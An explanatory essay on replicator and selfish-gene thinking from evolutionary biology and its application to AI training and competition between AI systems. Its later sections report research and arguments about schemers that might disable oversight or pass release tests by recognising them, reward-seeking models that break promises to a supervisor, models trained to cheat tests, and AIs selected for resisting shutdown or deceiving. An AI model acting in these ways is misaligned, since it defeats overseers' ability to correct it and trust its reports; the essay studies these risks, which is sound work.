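# The selfish gene and replicator thinking applied to artificial intelligence

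## Genes as replicators and organisms as vehicles

The gene's-eye view of evolution holds that natural selection is fundamentally a competition between alternative versions of genes, and that bodies, families and species matter mainly through their effect on which versions get copied. The American biologist George Williams set out this view in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and the British zoologist Richard Dawkins popularized it and supplied much of its vocabulary in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Writers on artificial intelligence have since drawn on it to ask at what level an optimizer (a process such as natural selection, or the training of a neural network, that keeps whatever scores well) selects. They also take from it the expectation that AI systems that get copied will come under selection for getting copied. Both ideas rely on an argument about animals, parts of which biologists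 still dispute.

### A fleet herd and a herd of fleet deer

Williams began by asking whether animals have traits that exist for the good of the group. In the early 1960s many biologists assumed that they do. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had argued in 1962 that animals gauge how crowded their population is and limit their breeding for its benefit. In *Foxes in the Show*, his foreword to a new edition of Williams's book, Dawkins (2018) lists similar beliefs that students used to bring him, such as that old animals die to make room for the young, or that predators hunt "prudently" to spare their future prey.

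Williams answered with a contrast between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. Deer that outrun wolves leave more fawns, the fawns inherit their speed, and after enough generations every deer in the herd is fast. The herd is then fast because its members are, not because fast herds replaced slow ones. A real group adaptation would be a feature that evolved because groups with it outlasted or outbred groups without it, and a benefit to the group does not show that this happened. Williams's other example was a fox that keeps running along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow and make the next trip easier, but that is no reason to conclude that fox paws evolved to flatten snow.

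Williams allowed that selection between groups could happen. The trouble is that selection inside groups usually works faster. Put one unrestrained breeder into a population of restrained ones and it leaves more young than its neighbours, its young do the same, and restraint disappears long before the population has had time to go extinct and make way for a better-behaved one. (The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this episode as a warning about guessing what an optimizer will produce.)

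### Why the gene

Williams argued that selection can't preserve individual organisms any more than groups, because sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations of genes. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, the cell division called meiosis swaps stretches between its paired chromosomes and passes on half of the result. No child has its parent's full combination of genes, and grandchildren have smaller pieces of it. *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis* (Ågren, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which Williams used Socrates as an example. Socrates may have had many children, but when hemlock killed him, his genotype, the particular set of genes he carried, was lost too, since "meiosis and recombination destroy genotypes as surely as death". Some of his genes may still be around. Building an eye or a wing takes selection in the same direction over a great many generations,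 so something must persist that long, and in a sexual species only small pieces of chromosome do, in the form of copies.

Molecular biologists usually use "gene" to mean a stretch of DNA that codes for some product, but Williams and Dawkins meant any piece of chromosome, however long, that recombination leaves intact for enough generations for selection to act on it. Ågren points out that the whole mitochondrial genome is a single gene by this definition. Williams also gave a quantitative version, in which selection for or against the gene must be several times stronger than its rate of spontaneous change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that this is a definition, not a discovery, and that nothing in it requires DNA.

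Critics have often objected that selection cannot pick out a single gene, because most genes affect many parts of the body and most traits depend on many genes. Williams replied that however complex the interactions, swapping one version of a gene for another "will have an arithmetic mean effect on fitness". Averaged over all the bodies in which it occurs, the gene either raises or lowers its expected number of copies. The other genes are part of its environment, like the climate. That seems right, but an average can hide important differences. A gene that helps in half its bodies and harms in the other half has a mean effect near zero, and a biologist can learn little from the mean alone about how the animal works.

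Dawkins generalized the concept of the gene to that of the replicator, which he defined in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Good replicators have longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Longevity is how long the line of copies lasts, since no single molecule of DNA lasts very long. Fecundity is the rate of copying, and fidelity is how closely the copies match the original.

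Many things get copied without mattering to evolution, so Dawkins singled out the replicators that do matter. The DNA in a hen's egg is a germ-line replicator because it could have descendants without limit. The DNA in her wing is also copied as cells divide, but that line ends when she dies. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, whereas a stretch of DNA that the cell never reads does not. Dawkins expected adaptations to serve the replicators that are both active and germ-line.

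The hen is a vehicle, the body that houses the replicators and interacts with the world. How well she survives and reproduces determines how many of their copies are passed on. She is not a replicator, because her chicks do not copy her body. If she loses a toe, they still hatch with all of theirs. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" for anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and thereby makes some replicators spread more than others. Dawkins grew less interested in the vehicle over time, and in 1994 he wrote that he had coined the term "not to praise it but to bury it", because a gene's effects can extend beyond the body, as when a spider's genes affect its web as well as its legs.

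### Selfish genes and altruistic animals

A gene is called "selfish" if its effects make it more numerous relative to its alleles, the alternative versions that could occupy the same place on the chromosome. The term doesn't imply a motive, since genes have none, and a selfish gene can produce a self-sacrificing animal.

The English biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help a relative will spread if

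rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries the same gene by descent from a shared ancestor. For full siblings r is one half. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring and thereby lets its sister raise three more. The gene behind this behaviour loses 1 and gains ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it spreads, and an observer sees altruism. If the beneficiary is a half-sister, with r at one quarter, the gain is only 0.75 and the gene dwindles. The calculation involves no concern for sisters and no benefit to the species.

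### The t haplotype in mice

What is good for the gene is usually good for the body too, which makes the two views hard to tell apart. They differ when a gene spreads at its carriers' expense. The best-studied example is the t haplotype, a large block of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. A male with one copy makes t-bearing and normal sperm in equal numbers. But, as *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* describes, the block acts as both poison and antidote, crippling the tails of the normal sperm and sparing the sperm that carry it. Females pass it on at the usual rate of one half.

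In laboratory crosses, *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found the t in 89.7% of 175 pups with a carrier father and a normal mother, and in 51.8% of 203 pups where only the mother was a carrier. A 2026 review, *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, gives a range of 90 to 100% for males. So take 0.9 for males and 0.5 for females. In a population of steady size each mouse leaves two offspring on average, and while the t is rare nearly all carriers have one copy and mate with non-carriers. Half the carriers are male. The average carrier therefore leaves

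2 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 1.4

carrier offspring, where an ordinary gene would manage 1. Ten generations at that rate multiply the carriers about 29 times, and the mice have not become better at anything.

The t's spread is limited because mice with two copies die as embryos or are sterile, depending on the variant. For a lethal variant, let x be the share of adults that carry a single copy. Then 0.9x of sperm and 0.5x of eggs bear the t, a fraction 0.45x² of embryos inherit it from both parents and die, and the carriers' share in the next generation is (1.4x − 0.9x²)/(1 − 0.45x²). This share stops changing at x = 2/3, and selection keeps the population there even though a fifth of all embryos die each generation.

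The t is less common than this in real mice. According to the review, between none and about 30% of the mice in a population carry it, so this arithmetic leaves something out. Part of the explanation may be that the drive is weaker than assumed when both parents are carriers. In those crosses, *Mate choice* found the t in 78.6% of the pups born, compared with the expected 90.7%. Another possible factor is polyandry, in which females mate with several males, because a male carrier has half his sperm crippled and so has fewer to compete with a rival's.

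### The Price equation

The American George Price, working in London, published in 1970 a formula that makes this sort of bookkeeping exact:

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each individual, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, v, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. It is positive if tall deer outbreed short ones and zero if height makes no difference to breeding. The last term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It is zero if offspring match their parents on average. The equation follows from algebra alone, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful for separating change due to selection from change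 due to imperfect inheritance, and the division depends on what the user decides to count.

The t haplotype in mice shows how much the split between covariance and transmission depends on the unit counted. If 1% of mice have one copy of the t and the rest have none, it makes up 0.5% of all copies at its place on the chromosome. With mice as the units, the covariance is zero because carriers have as many offspring as other mice. But 70% of the copies that carriers pass on are t, compared with half of the copies they have, so the transmission term is 1% × 0.2. The t rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, entirely through biased inheritance. With gene copies as the units, each t leaves 1.4 copies where the average is 1, and each copy is faithful, so the whole 0.2-point rise falls under covariance and counts as natural selection.

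### The dispute over levels

For decades biologists argued over "the" unit of selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith credits Hull with showing that the phrase combined two roles: the replicator, which gets copied, and the interactor, which interacts with the world so that some copies do better than others. Someone can hold that only genes are replicators and also that deer, hives or whole populations are interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates out two further questions, who benefits in the long run and which entities end up with adaptations, and finds that much of the dispute came from people answering different questions.

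Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, made a similar complaint in 1980. He said that Williams's allies had refuted selection for the advantage of the group and then concluded that selection was almost wholly genic, when groups could also play a part in evolution without acquiring adaptations of their own. The encyclopedia describes the criticism as fair, and by 1985 Williams himself had come to accept that selection between populations must play a role in evolution, though he still denied that it was important for the origin of adaptations. Dawkins has conceded less. In the 2018 foreword he insists that group selection lacks the power to build anything complex, since animals have eyes and wings while species and ecosystems have no organs. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson have long defended group selection, but they still call the 1966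 book a landmark and dedicated their commentary, *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, to Williams.

Meanwhile, group selection had returned in mathematical form. Applied to groups, the Price equation splits change in a trait into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to change within them. Imagine two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each animal leaves one offspring plus a bonus equal to the proportion of altruists in its group, minus 0.1 if it is an altruist. The altruists' share falls from 80% to 79.1% in the first group and from 20% to 18.6% in the second. But the first group grows so much more than the second that the altruists' overall share rises from 50% to 54.5%.

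Hamilton's rule applies to the same case without a separate term for selection between groups. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, and the average non-altruist in one that is 32% altruist. The difference, 0.36, is relatedness in the statistical sense. Each altruist confers a total benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1, and because 0.36 × 1 is greater than 0.1, the rule predicts that altruism will increase. Both methods predict the same increase because they divide the same sum in different ways.

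Not everyone accepts that the two are equivalent in general. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and a group of kin-selection theorists replied that it holds very widely. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha later argued that the two sides were using different formulas. Nowak and his colleagues treated b and c as fixed quantities in a restrictive model, while the kin-selection theorists treated them as statistical averages that can describe almost any case. Okasha has also argued that two models can predict identical changes in gene frequency but represent the causes of those changes differently. The algebra therefore cannot settle which causal account is right.

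John Maynard Smith made what may be the most useful remark in the dispute in 1987, in a passage where he took some blame for the confusion. He wrote that there is no reason to expect groups to evolve traits that ensure their own survival unless they are isolated enough "for like to beget like". We can check this condition in the example above, where altruism keeps rising only if new groups continue to differ from each other as the old ones did, and falls if all the offspring are mixed evenly.

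### The book at fifty

People were still arguing about *The Selfish Gene* when it turned fifty in 2026. Weir (2026) defended the book in *Crystallising Darwinism* in June. The same month, Andrew Brown complained in a *Church Times* column that Dawkins had "denied all agency to the agents who actually do the selecting". In October, the historian of biology Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that readers would do better with other books. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) replied on his blog in *Nathaniel Comfort's misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50*.

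Comfort, as Coyne quotes him, objects that the gene's-eye view is deterministic and makes organisms passive, and he takes it to imply that traits such as aggression are hard-wired. He favours the "extended evolutionary synthesis", a programme that gives more weight to how organisms remodel their surroundings, adjust their own development and pass on chemical marks on their DNA. Coyne replies that standard theory can accommodate all of these. For instance, a chemical mark can drive evolution only if DNA carrying it replicates more than DNA without it.

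Coyne is plainly right about aggression, as Hamilton's rule shows. Comfort also calls the organism a "mere 'replicator'", which Dawkins always denied it was. The charge of passivity is stronger. Coyne readily accepts it, writing that organisms are passive because genes shaped whatever they do. But organisms can be shaped by genes and still be causes themselves, and in Hull's account their success or failure is what makes some genes outnumber others. Working biologists seem to agree in practice. Ågren cites the popularity of Hamilton's theory, which treats the individual as the agent, as evidence that the organism remained central to the subject.

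### Replicators that are not genes

Dawkins ended the 1976 book by proposing that human culture contains a second replicator, which he named the meme and described as "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". His examples were tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. They spread from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes spread from body to body. Robert Aunger, who has written two books on memes, says that Dawkins did not intend to found a field and only wanted an example to show that replication is not confined to genes.

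The general principle behind the example is called universal Darwinism. According to Susan Blackmore in *Gene and Meme*, evolution is inevitable whenever information is copied with variation and selection. Some philosophers think natural selection does not require copying, because it can work wherever parents produce offspring that resemble them.

"Inevitable" is too strong, however, for the building of complex adaptations, because Williams's definition requires selection to outpace the rate at which a replicator changes on its own. If every teller reworks a joke, it changes faster than listeners' preferences can sort its versions, so improvements don't accumulate. Selection works better on a chain letter, which changes less, and would work better still on a computer program that copies itself exactly.

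## Which level an optimizer works at

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought Williams's argument into the discussion of AI in a long series of essays for the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2007 and 2008. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007) he explained why several of the essays dealt with evolution. People can argue that almost any goal supports the policy they already favour, and usually nobody can prove them wrong. Such arguments can be tested in the case of natural selection, because we know the criterion, no one's kindness or politics affected the outcome, and we can compare what biologists predicted with what animals do.

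Yudkowsky took from Williams the rule that people trying to predict what an optimizer will produce should find out what it selects among and by what criterion, and ignore what they would like it to produce.

### Foxes and rabbits

His main example, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), is the old belief that predators limit their breeding to spare their prey. Within one population of foxes, this fails for the reason Williams gave. Restraint might still seem able to spread if the foxes lived in territories that rarely exchanged members. Foxes in territories where they bred freely would eat all the rabbits and starve, while those in territories where they held back would survive and send out colonists.

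It could, but the rabbits that a restrained fox leaves alone are there for every fox nearby, including the unrestrained ones and their more numerous cubs. Restraint can only spread if its benefits go mainly to other restrained foxes. The condition is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with F_ST in place of r:

C/B < F_ST

Yudkowsky describes F_ST as the average relatedness between a fox and a random neighbour who benefits. Population geneticists calculate it as the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every territory has the same mix of foxes and 1 if each territory has only one type.

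The two groups in the earlier example, with 80% and 20% altruists, have an F_ST of 0.36, which is very high. If the territories had 55% and 45% restrained foxes instead, F_ST would be 0.01, and for restraint to spread, the neighbours would have to gain more than a hundred times what the restrained fox lost.

Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruists lose 3% of their fitness, an all-altruist group is twice as fit as an all-selfish one, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the dead. Both types persist in groups of 25. Selfishness takes over completely if group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss rises to 6%. When the loss exceeds 10%, altruism survives only in groups of about five.

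He accepts that selection between groups is real and that enforcement, such as punishing cheats, changes the calculation. He also accepts that an animal may do best by laying four big eggs instead of eight small ones, which looks like restraint but serves its own reproduction. He offers little evidence from nature (he says he has forgotten which species the biologists argued about), but the arithmetic puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects restraint.

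### Wade's beetles

As evidence, the essay cites an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected populations of beetles for having few adults. According to Yudkowsky, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding.

But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), notes that he does not see this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. Biologists usually cite Wade's experiments for a different finding, that selection between groups can work when an experimenter enforces it. Wade chose which populations founded the next ones, and this made their sizes diverge. Flour beetles do eat their own young, and cannibalism is a plausible response to selection for small populations, since eating a rival's larvae keeps numbers down without reducing one's own breeding. Without better support, though,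 the cannibalism story illustrates the reasoning but shouldn't count as a test of it. This is a problem for *Fake Optimization Criteria*, which uses the same story as its example of a prediction checked against a laboratory result.

The argument holds without the beetle example, because selecting for small populations favours anything that makes populations small, and restraint is only one way to do that. Yudkowsky thinks biologists settled on restraint because they found it beautiful, then looked for a mechanism. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), he argued more generally that people looking for a solution first consider the options they like, then expect an optimizer with quite different preferences to arrive at the same one.

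### What selection favours and what people want

Even if we know the selection criterion, we still don't know what the resulting creature will want. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky took up the argument by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides that organisms carry out the behaviours selection gave them rather than aim to reproduce.

Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar. Selection favoured genes that left more copies, and it produced a sensor on the tongue, connected to circuits that make people want more of whatever they have just eaten. People want chocolate rather than more copies of their genes. For most of human history, satisfying that desire also helped their genes spread, because sweet food was scarce and nourishing. Now that it is cheap, the same sensor and desire can make people less healthy and leave them with fewer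 children. The taste buds have not changed in response, and Yudkowsky compares them to a screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit the wrong kind of screw.

Contraception is the starker case. People who use it want sex, and often love and children too, but they do not want as many copies of their genes as possible. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce people who want that. Such people would eat because food helps them reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets became harmful.

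Part of his answer is that evolution is a weak optimizer. It cannot redesign a brain from scratch, and even small improvements spread slowly. By the usual approximation, a new mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a large population. In a population of 100,000, a successful one takes about 770 generations to spread. The rest of his answer is that no brain had the concept of natural selection until humans thought of it less than two centuries ago. By then, animals had been learning from rewards such as sweetness for millions of years. When some animals evolved the ability to plan, they used it to get the things they already liked.

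### The analogy with training, and its critics

Evolution selected strongly for the spread of genes and produced creatures who want many other things. This became the standard analogy for inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A company that trains a neural network to score well on some measure might likewise get a network that pursues something else, and might not notice until circumstances changed. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this problem "inner alignment" in 2019.

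The AI researcher Quintin Pope and others object that evolution and training work on different things. Evolution selects genomes, which specify a brain's rough layout, reward circuits and learning rules, but not a person's goals. Those develop through a lifetime of experience. Evolution could not correct what a brain had learned, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the network's own connections in response to what the network does. On this view, training is much more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Pope adds that people who use contraception grew up in a world that had it, so they learned different things from ancestral humans. Their behavior is therefore not a case of ancestral goals failing in a new environment.

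This is a good objection, and it means we can't infer the odds of misalignment from human history. But the problem remains, because training responds only to what the network does on the training examples, and different goals can produce the same behaviour there. In one machine-learning experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how such unintended goals arise by placing agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

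The analogy may also mislead in the other direction. Yudkowsky argues that evolution built no fitness-maximizers partly because no brain had the concept of fitness. A modern language model's training data includes a great deal about how developers train such models, so the model could aim at what its training rewards in a way that no ancestral human could aim at fitness.

### What reinforcement learning selects

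In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Selection therefore acts directly on answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that the Price equation describes this process exactly. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average level of any trait changes by the covariance between that ratio and the trait, and the equation's transmission term is zero for traits visible in the answer itself.

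A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself. Suppose users offer hints and half of a model's answers follow them. Of those answers, 50% are correct, compared with 30% of the rest. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.15 and of every wrong one by 0.9, answers that follow the hint become 2.5% more likely on average. Their share rises from 50% to 51.25%, even though the grader scores only correctness.

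Soubki and colleagues tested this on an open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a user's suggested answer as a hint, and rewarded only correct answers. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, and the equation's estimates closely matched the measured change. The model is very small and the task is easy, but the derivation does not depend on model size.

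### Patterns of thought that score equally well

In December 2025, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, which applies the same reasoning to "cognitive patterns", computations inside a network that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A pattern's influence over behaviour corresponds to a gene's frequency.

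Suppose training rewards a coding model for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that judges its work. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something close to it, such as continued influence over the model's behaviour. A schemer wants something beyond training, perhaps long-term power, but it also seeks reward because a model that scores badly won't reach a position where it could get what it wants. A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing whatever tests are present and flattering the judge, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

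If they are competent, a model that wants reward, a schemer and a kludge of drives all write the same code during training, so updates that respond to the code cannot favour one over another. After training, the schemer might try to disable oversight once it had a real chance of success, while the kludge might carry on much as before or do something odd where its drives no longer fit together. A model with the motivation its developers intended may score worse than any of these, because it will do what they meant and fail a faulty test that a model that wants reward will pass.

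Which behaviour training strengthens depends on the starting model as well as the scores. That model has already learned from a huge amount of human text, and training can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes tries. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can work mainly by choosing among strategies learned in that earlier stage, and that improving those strategies sometimes plays a smaller part. Simpler or faster patterns may also have an advantage.

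Developers select again when they decide which model to release. As a test, they might offer a model high reward for doing something plainly harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept and be detected, but a schemer that recognized the test would decline, so this screening could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise at all. One countermeasure is to tell the model during training that it may exploit a faulty test, so that exploiting it no longer means disobeying.

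### Do models follow the grader?

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically, so watching their behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI systems for deception), studied checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from different stages of an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

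The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. A model that cares about users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader's. The difference between the copies' behavior, which the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* calls the grader gap, measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. This gap tended to grow over the RL run. When the researchers made users' preferences conflict with developers', or either conflict with a fictional EU law, the corresponding gaps changed comparatively little.

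They then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

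Both versions of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than the checkpoint had before the extra training, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general. The late checkpoint's results are hard to explain this way, because it broke its promise about as often as before when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and became honest mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

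The method also passed a check on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model's average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86. But *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by one of the study's authors, stresses that cheating and reward-seeking are different. A game-playing program that spins a boat in circles to collect points is cheating without any concept of reward. A model that declines to cheat because a grader might notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves well.

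In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and the effect did not appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RL need not produce reward-seekers and that the details of the training matter.

### Why varied training might matter

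One such detail may be the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post that builds a toy model of training, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

A made-up example shows why. If 1,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets at most 100 attempts' worth of practice. If the same attempts are spread over 500 kinds, each such trick gets at most two. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can still improve with all 1,000 attempts, provided that what the model learns about one grader helps with the next.

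The toy model uses equations much like those biologists use for competing replicators. On each attempt, the model being trained either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, and whichever it does more often improves faster. In a single environment either can win, and reasoning about reward does so if it starts out more effective or improves quickly enough. Adding environments helps reasoning about reward, as long as it has some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. Under those conditions, adding environments can let it win even if the model very rarely reasons about reward at the start.

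The result depends mostly on those conditions. The toy model assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward, which the post describes as unrealistic. It also puts every attempt into one of two categories, though real reasoning may mix them.

Testing such ideas requires measurements from real training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on a range of models and RL pipelines, and offer it as a shared way to compare arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

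Honesty, like reward-seeking, could also be a disposition that works across many tasks, if graders reward it consistently. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. They found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and these improvements held up under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, although a model that had learned to guess what graders want could also do well on those benchmarks.

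## When copying AI systems would evolve

Training selects among a single model's possible behaviours. Once developers release their models, whole systems compete for users, computers and imitators. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition amounts to natural selection and will favour AI systems that act against human interests.

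Others had made similar arguments before him. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that if colonizers race to settle space, the frontier will end up held by those who burn every resource they reach to go further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could favour beings that had given up most of what people value to become more efficient.

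### Hendrycks's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. They vary already, and he expects this to continue because an army and an advertiser, for example, will adapt a general model to different purposes.

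Resemblance, which Hendrycks calls retention, is an even easier condition to meet. A developer can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), adjust an old model to make a new one, or train a new model on an old one's output. Even developers who start from scratch reuse network designs and datasets that worked before. Hendrycks's argument requires only some similarity between successive versions, because the Price equation applies even when copying is inexact.

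Some systems will also spread more than others because they are useful, seem useful, or are hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in daily operations that turning it off would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive, although nobody set out to select AIs that resist shutdown.

So far the argument applies equally well to web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Chrome spread because it suited its users, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome, all without anyone losing control. Hendrycks's more alarming conclusion also requires that competition weakens human control and that selection favours selfishness.

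He argues that competition will push firms to delegate more to AI and check it less, because a firm that checks all its AI's decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Some firms will also loosen their AI's rules. In one of his examples, a company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The AI with the looser rule may seldom break the law, but it can do so whenever that would give it an advantage. He sees an early form of this trend in AI's history. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, but they later gave up that transparency because neural networks performed better.

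Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is malicious. A cuckoo is selfish in the same way when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. Animals sometimes evolve to help their relatives, or partners who will return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from AIs that surpass them at everything. Hamilton's rule supports his doubt about help between relatives, since people and AIs have no shared ancestry to make their relatedness, r, positive. Identical copies of one model would have an r of 1, so selection could favour great sacrifices among them.

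This definition is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a steam drill that replaces workers is selfish too. A system can spread at people's expense without deceiving anyone or seeking power, so Hendrycks needs another reason to expect the deceptive, power-seeking agents he warns about. His main reason is that deception and power will help AIs spread in a market where people have stopped checking them.

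### Are replication and competition enough?

Yudkowsky answered a similar argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would never end, because selection pressure will always exist wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. In response, Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be.

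When a program is copied perfectly, the Price equation gives zero change in the copies' average traits, however much they multiply and compete. The copies are identical, so no trait varies and none can covary with reproduction.

Now suppose that 1% of the copies have a change that makes them copy 10% faster. The ratio of changed to unchanged copies starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so if p is the variant's share after t generations,

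p/(1 − p) = (1/99) × 1.1^t

The share is 2.55% after 10 generations, 54% after 50 and just over 99% after 100.

A population expanding into empty space may run out of room before that many generations have passed. If one of 100 initial copies is the faster variant and the ordinary ones double each round, there are more than 100 million copies after 20 rounds, and the variant still accounts for only 6% of them. If the copies have now filled every computer they can reach, the variant's share stays at 6% until old copies die and make room for new ones. Yudkowsky makes this point about nanodevices, hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves. They could consume the whole Earth within a few generations, and after that there would be almost no births for selection to act on.

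He concludes that the evolution of complex adaptations requires more conditions than Lewontin listed. The table applies each condition to the AI models that companies release today.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Today's AI models |
|---|---|
| Things that replicate | Met, since weights are a computer file, but people usually do the copying |
| Substantial variation in characteristics | Absent among copies of one model, large between different models and customized versions |
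| Substantial variation in reproduction | Met: a few models run on huge numbers of computers and most have few users |
| A persistent correlation between characteristics and reproduction | Partly met: users go on wanting capable, cheap models, but other preferences change |
| Faithful inheritance over many generations | Perfect for copies, loose between a model and its successor |
| Frequent births of a large part of the population | Met: developers often replace their leading models within months |
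| Many repetitions of all this | Not met: each company's line of models is still short |

The conditions on variation and inheritance are hard to meet together. Copying a model exactly produces no variation, and new models vary but inherit only loosely from earlier ones. Yudkowsky found the same problem with corporations, which compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies that don't much resemble them. If the resemblance has faded by the fourth generation, only about four generations' worth of selection can accumulate. Copying DNA, by contrast, introduces roughly one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a slightly helpful gene has time to spread before another gene that depends on it evolves.

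Most of a corporation's complexity therefore comes from the people who designed it, and bankruptcy only removes some of the results. The same seems true of AI models today. Engineers and training produce their abilities, and the market selects among a fairly small number of finished products.

Hendrycks could reply that this will change. He expects AIs to take over the design of their successors, and thinks millions or billions of generations could then pass within a human lifetime. That would supply the missing repetitions, but how faithful inheritance would be depends on how much of its own design each AI changes when it creates the next.

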